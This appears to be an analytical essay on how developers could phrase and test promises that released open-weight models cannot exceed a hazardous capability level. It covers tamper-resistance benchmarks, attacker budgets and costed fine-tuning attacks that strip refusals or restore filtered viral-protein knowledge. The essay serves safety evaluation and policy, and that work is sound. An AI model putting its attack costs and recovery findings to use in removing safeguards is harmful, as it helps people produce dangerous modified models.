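Their list is a sensible research programme, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release the weights before most of the problems are solved. It can already use the tampering test and the staged release. The two work well together because a few months of hosted access would give outside testers time to attack the model as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss, without the limit of 14 business days.

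## What should "cannot exceed" mean for model weights?

Nvidia's H20 chip has a total processing performance of 2,368, which anyone can check using the data sheet. No developer can give a comparable figure for a model's skill at hacking or biology, so a promise that a released model "cannot exceed" some level is ambiguous. Under some readings the developer commits to very little, and under at least one it commits to more than any developer can deliver.

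### Chips and weights compared

| Question | Chip | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the withheld ability physically absent? | Sometimes, if the maker never built the circuits; a fuse comes close | Sometimes, after data filtering, but training can add it |
| Does the buyer pay per unit or once? | Once for a software unlock, per unit for hardware work | Once |
| Are copies free? | Only copies of the unlocking software | Yes, apart from storage |
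| Can the maker update or recall the product? | Only if the owner cooperates, but it can change later units | Only if the user cooperates, and old copies stay available |
| Can anyone calculate a peak from the specification? | Yes | No |

Chip limits imposed by software are the ones most like limits on model weights. Nvidia's limiter left the mining ability of its gaming cards intact, much as refusal training leaves a model's knowledge intact. In both cases, one person's work could unlock the ability for everyone else.

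Nobody has publicly turned a fused-off block of a chip back on, but a model has nothing that works like a fuse, because the buyer can overwrite every weight.

The cost of removal also grows differently, because memory has to be added to each RTX 4090 separately, while a model has to be modified only once. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can then publish the modified model for ordinary users. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

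Free copies don't mean free use, since few people have the hardware to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Neither a chipmaker nor a model developer can recall a product from an unwilling owner, but a chipmaker has more influence over later buyers. A miner who wanted a newly made RTX 3060 after May 2021 had to take Nvidia's revised version. After a developer releases an improved model, people can still download the old version from someone else.

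### A peak that nobody can calculate

A chip's peak performance follows from its specification, and its circuits limit how much an unlock could raise it. If the H20 contains the same silicon as the H100, as most accounts say, switching on all 144 processing blocks at the H100's clock speed would give a figure of about 17,300. That is far above 2,368, but it is a definite maximum, and an official worried about unlocking could base a rule on it.

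A model's specification gives no such maximum. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more training, yet it solved 81 percent of Moonshot's hacking tasks, while K3 solved 33 percent. Size doesn't predict how well a model holds up under harmful fine-tuning either. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) compared eleven small open-weight models, and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights held up better than the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion.

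A model's ability also depends on how people use it. It may fail at a task on the first attempt and succeed on the hundredth, or succeed only with a search engine. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little fine-tuning and longer reasoning took models well beyond their advertised abilities, and write that researchers don't yet understand these hidden abilities well.

Even for chips, the calculated peak applies only to a single chip, and a buyer can connect thousands of them. But a regulator can at least add up the chips.

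### Four readings of the promise

| Reading | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| As shipped | The model stays below the level if nobody modifies it |
| Within a budget | It stays below after any modification within a stated budget of computing, data, skill and time |
| Developer's best attempt | It stays below after the strongest modification the developer can make |
| No modification | Nobody can ever raise it above the level |

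A promise that a model cannot exceed a limit **as shipped** is the easiest to check but the least useful for a downloaded model. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score did not show the ability that OpenAI's further training brought out.

The promise makes more sense for a hosted model, because the developer controls the version that people use. Tse and colleagues accept judging closed models with their filters and monitoring in place, but they don't accept judging open models this way. The 2022 American export rule made a similar choice for chips by counting any link speed that a chip was "programmable to have".

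**No modification.** This promise fails for any trainable model big enough to have the ability in question. Suppose a developer releases the weights θ for a network of a certain design. The buyer can replace θ with any other numbers that fit the same design, so:

highest ability after unlimited modification = ability of the best weights the design can hold

The released weights don't appear on the right-hand side, so the developer's changes to them affect only how much work the buyer has to do. In the worst case, the buyer can discard the weights and train the network from scratch. This may cost as much as training the original model did, but the promise made no exception for expensive attacks. Casper and colleagues reach the same conclusion from experimental evidence.

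A network can be too small to learn a dangerous skill. That limit is real, but it comes from the network's size, so it would apply equally to a model that nobody had tried to make safe.

A developer could come closer to this promise by preventing the buyer from changing the weights, which means not releasing them in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this. The developer can keep some of the model's layers on its own server, tie the model to secure hardware, or encrypt it so that it runs without anyone being able to read it. Current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but K3.1 Pro has more than 25,000 times as many. Keeping some layers on a server is more practical, but it is slower, and attackers have easily reconstructed the private layers of small models. Nobody knows how hard this would be with a large model.

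**Developer's best attempt.** OpenAI used this standard for gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Tse and colleagues recommend a similar standard, which judges an open model by what a well-resourced actor could get out of it through fine-tuning. They would also set the permitted level lower than for a closed model, because the developer can't add protection later.

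A developer usually knows its model better than anyone else and has more computing power than most attackers, so its best attack on it is a fairly demanding test. But a simulated attack only shows that the model can reach at least a certain level. A better attack might take it higher, so Tse and colleagues go too far when they say that simulated attacks give a tighter upper bound on the worst case.

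The promise is also hard for outsiders to check. "The strongest modification the developer can make" depends on private methods, and a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to look for an attack that would prevent the release. Its attacks also get stronger as its methods improve, so the meaning of the promise changes each year. If the developer publishes what it spent, what data it used and how it trained the model, outsiders can judge how hard it tried. Those details are also most of what it would need to specify in a promise that covers only modifications within a stated budget.

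### What a budget has to include

A promise within a budget can be written like this:

cost(a) > B for every attack a in the set A

Here cost(a) is the cost of attack a when the model first reaches the forbidden level, and B is the budget. Rosati and colleagues use a similar definition in their work on filtering, with cost measured in training steps. The promise holds only if even the cheapest attack in the set costs at least B. One success below B refutes it, but a cheaper attack may still exist however many attempts fail.

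To make the promise checkable, a developer would need to state at least the following:

- the level, and the test that measures it
- the kinds of modification it covers, such as further training, direct edits to the weights or merging with another model
- the computing, including failed runs and the search for good settings
- the data, and what it would cost to assemble
- the attacker's skill and time, and whether AI agents do some of the work
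- how much ordinary ability the modified model may lose
- the tools and documents the model can use, and how many attempts it gets
- the date of the test and the date when the promise expires

Some of the work in an attack is easy to overlook. An attacker who repeats the search for settings that Hossain and colleagues ran for TamperBench has to run each attack 40 times, while one who copies the best settings from a published paper runs it once. Rosati and colleagues point out that if the attacker changes the model before training starts, counting only the training steps understates the work involved.

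The result also depends on how much ordinary ability the model is allowed to lose. TamperBench found more harmful versions when it raised the permitted loss from 10 to 20 percent, and the scores of two of the smaller Qwen3 models rose especially sharply. A criminal who needs a model for one narrow purpose might accept a much greater loss.

### Describing the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, offers a ready-made way to state the attacker's resources. It describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the dangerous field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from under a day to over six months.

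Zhang argues that nobody can reliably interpret an evaluation that doesn't specify its attacker. Two laboratories may seem to measure the same risk when one assumes a lone amateur and the other a well-funded team. Filling in all six attributes before the test would make such differences visible. It would also stop a developer from waiting for the results and then choosing an attacker that its model withstands.

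The tiers are too coarse to replace actual figures, though. Removing GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals took ten examples and cost less than 20 cents, while restoring the largest filtered protein model cost up to $79. Both amounts fall in the lowest money tier, although one is about 400 times the other. The tiers work better for skill and organisation, which have no natural unit.

The attributes also describe the person who modifies the model, who may not be the person who uses it. A promise that holds only against amateurs therefore offers little protection, because they could use a model that an expert has modified.

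### Tools, retrieval and an expiry date

A developer who tests a model without tools can make promises only about its use without tools. The filtered Deep Ignorance models, for example, did well when given the relevant abstract. Casper and colleagues know of no test that directly compares a large model that knows a subject with one that doesn't but can search. They expect a difference, because human experts search more effectively in their own field than outsiders do. They also report that no existing safeguard both prevents a model from using dangerous documents and survives tampering.

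Until someone runs that test, a cautious developer would measure the modified model with access to a search tool and a collection of relevant papers. This makes the measurement more expensive and makes the result depend on the quality of the search tool, which is another reason to date the result.

Any such promise goes out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the developer changes the training data, the training methods, the model's design, its tools or the way it is made available. These are sensible triggers for a product still in development. After release, the file stays the same, but someone may publish a cheaper attack or a useful dataset, and computing gets cheaper every year. Stating the budget in operations as well as dollars removes the effect of hardware prices, but not of better methods. An expiry date tells people when to stop relying on the old result, though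 it doesn't withdraw the model.

### How existing measures fit

Researchers already report several numbers that could go into such a promise.

**Steps survived** is the most common measure and the least reliable. In the relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, a model unlearned with gradient difference took an average of 223 steps to regain the target score at one learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248 steps across runs. Doubling the learning rate cut the average to 70 steps. A figure like "223 steps" is therefore a poor guide to how much training an attacker would need, unless it is reported with the settings and the best result from several runs.

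**Recovery cost** is closer to what a budget needs, because people can compare it with an attacker's resources. It also has a clear end point, the performance of an unlimited version of the same model. But that end point may be the wrong level, since a model could become dangerous well before it recovers fully, or recover fully and still be harmless. And without an unlimited version to compare against, a developer would have to choose a fixed score instead.

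**The tamper resistance integral**, or TRI, is Dahlgren and Muhamed's attempt to summarise a whole attack in one number. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. At each point they calculate:

score at step t = (1 − share of hazardous biology questions answered correctly) × (average score on three general tests)

The TRI is the area under this score over the whole attack. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so the TRI is evidently an average over the 500 steps. Because the score multiplies its two parts, a model must be both safe and useful to get a high score.

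In a made-up example, two models both start with a score of 0.45 and end with 0.24. The first keeps its initial score for 400 steps and then collapses, while the second collapses at step 50. Testing only at the beginning and end would rate them equally, but the first would have a TRI of about 0.41 and the second about 0.26.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
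| Llama 3.1 8B, no added defence | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activity during safety training so that it learns to behave well anyway. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that it gives the best balance among the defended models and beats the undefended one. But the margin is only 0.005, and in another experiment, halving the number of examples per step changed the undefended model's TRI by 0.022. They also used only 100 questions from each test, so the ranking of the two models could easily be due to chance.

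The TAR model is much more clearly last, whether one uses the 0.145 in the paper's table or the 0.161 in its text. Averaged over the attack, it got only about 8 percent of the hazardous questions right, far below what guessing would get, so it presumably failed to give a valid answer much of the time. Its general score was also poor, at 14 percent. TamperBench had found a similar loss of ability in a TAR model.

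A "cannot exceed" promise should be judged by the highest hazardous score that the model reaches, while remaining useful, at any point in the worst of the attacks. Dahlgren and Muhamed are right to follow the whole attack, but an average is the wrong summary for this purpose. They found that models sometimes got worse and then partly recovered during fine-tuning, and an attacker can save a copy at every stage and keep the most dangerous one. A model that stays safe for 499 steps and fails at step 500 would have an excellent TRI but would not meet a 500-step limit.

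The attacks in these tests are also short. Each runs for 500 steps of eight examples, with no example longer than 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most 8.2 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million against their filtered models, about 37 times as many. The TRI is best suited to comparing defences under the same conditions with little compute, and it would be more informative with a longer attack and several learning rates.

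### The protein result as a promise

The study of protein models by Maiwald and colleagues is a good candidate for restating as a promise within a budget, because they trained an unfiltered twin and reported their assumptions in detail. Their largest model has 3 billion weights and learned from data without viral proteins or their close relatives. The promise would look like this:

| Part of the promise | Value |
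|---|---|
| Level | The unfiltered twin's performance |
| Test | Predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins that neither model trained on |
| Modification | Further training of all the weights |
| Computing | 14 exaFLOPs, or about 12 hours on one H100 |
| Price | $47 at $4 an hour |
| Data | Viral proteins left out of the original training, at no cost because most are public |
| Skill | Someone who can already train a protein model |
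| Tools | None |
| Permitted loss | Slightly worse predictions for other proteins |
| Evidence | One run, published in October 2026 |
| Expiry | October 2027, or the first cheaper attack |

The budget is $47 rather than $79 because the promise can cover only an amount of computing after which the model had not yet recovered. The researchers measured recovery by scoring this model after 500, 1,500, 3,000 and 5,000 steps. It was still below its twin after 3,000 steps, or about 14 exaFLOPs by their count, but had caught up by 5,000 steps, or about 24 exaFLOPs.

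The budget depends heavily on the test. At predicting the effects of mutations, the model caught up after between 4.8 and 7.1 exaFLOPs, so a promise based on that test would cover only 4.8 exaFLOPs, or about $16. A developer who wanted an impressive figure would choose the first test, though the mutation test is closer to what someone altering a virus would need.

The compute needed for recovery also depends on which viruses are tested. In a model with 650 million weights, recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. It took only 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs for viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, and for influenza A the model had caught up by the first check. The headline figure comes from the slowest group, so it overstates the protection for dangerous pathogens, where protection matters most.

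The promise also covers only one way of modifying the model. Maiwald and colleagues say that cheaper ways may exist, including editing the weights directly and giving the model related sequences as input. They did not test these, so their results don't support a promise that covers every modification costing less than $47. No accepted test connects these scores to the ability to cause harm, so nobody can say how dangerous the model is at the level in the table.

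In Zhang's terms, this result should not reassure anyone. An attacker would need high technical skill to break the promise, but the money required falls in the lowest tier, the rented computing is publicly available, and one person could run the training in less than a day.

### Does a stated budget create false confidence?

Critics can object that any such figure will make people feel safer than they should. If a developer writes "withstands attacks costing up to $100,000", officials and customers may forget the conditions attached to that number. A developer may also design a safeguard to pass the known test. Casper and colleagues worry that the lack of common tests rewards superficial safeguards, but a common test with a fixed budget could reward them too.

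This objection has some force, since TAR's inventors had to cut their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds. Tse and colleagues warn that evaluation methods can lead reviewers to overestimate how durable a safeguard is, and say that estimates for open models should carry wider uncertainty. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal danger but can't establish safety. Zhang also recounts that Anthropic said in the same month that, even after extensive evaluations, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic at least controls access to that model, while developers who release open weights give up that control.

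The best reply is that every test has a budget, whether or not the developer states it. A company that reports only that its safeguards "proved robust" also stopped testing at some point, but readers can't tell whether it stopped after an hour or a month. Such a vague claim is harder to refute than a specific one, but no safer to believe. Qi and colleagues could show that TAR's protection was unreliable because its inventors had published their weights and said which attacks it should withstand.

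"No attack we tried for less than $100,000 succeeded" is more accurate than "withstands attacks up to $100,000". A developer could also describe the cheapest attack that did succeed and give its cost, leaving out details that would help someone repeat it. Decision-makers could assume that removing the limit costs much less than the tested budget, just as engineers load a bridge to only a fraction of its calculated strength.

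This reply works better for researchers than for regulators. A researcher can treat a failed promise as a useful result. But if an official permits a release because the model passed a test with a $100,000 attack budget, and someone finds a $500 attack a month later, the weights can't be recalled, despite the promise's expiry date and careful wording. The test budget for a release decision therefore has to match what the best-equipped group likely to publish a modified copy could spend, which could be millions of dollars for the most capable models.
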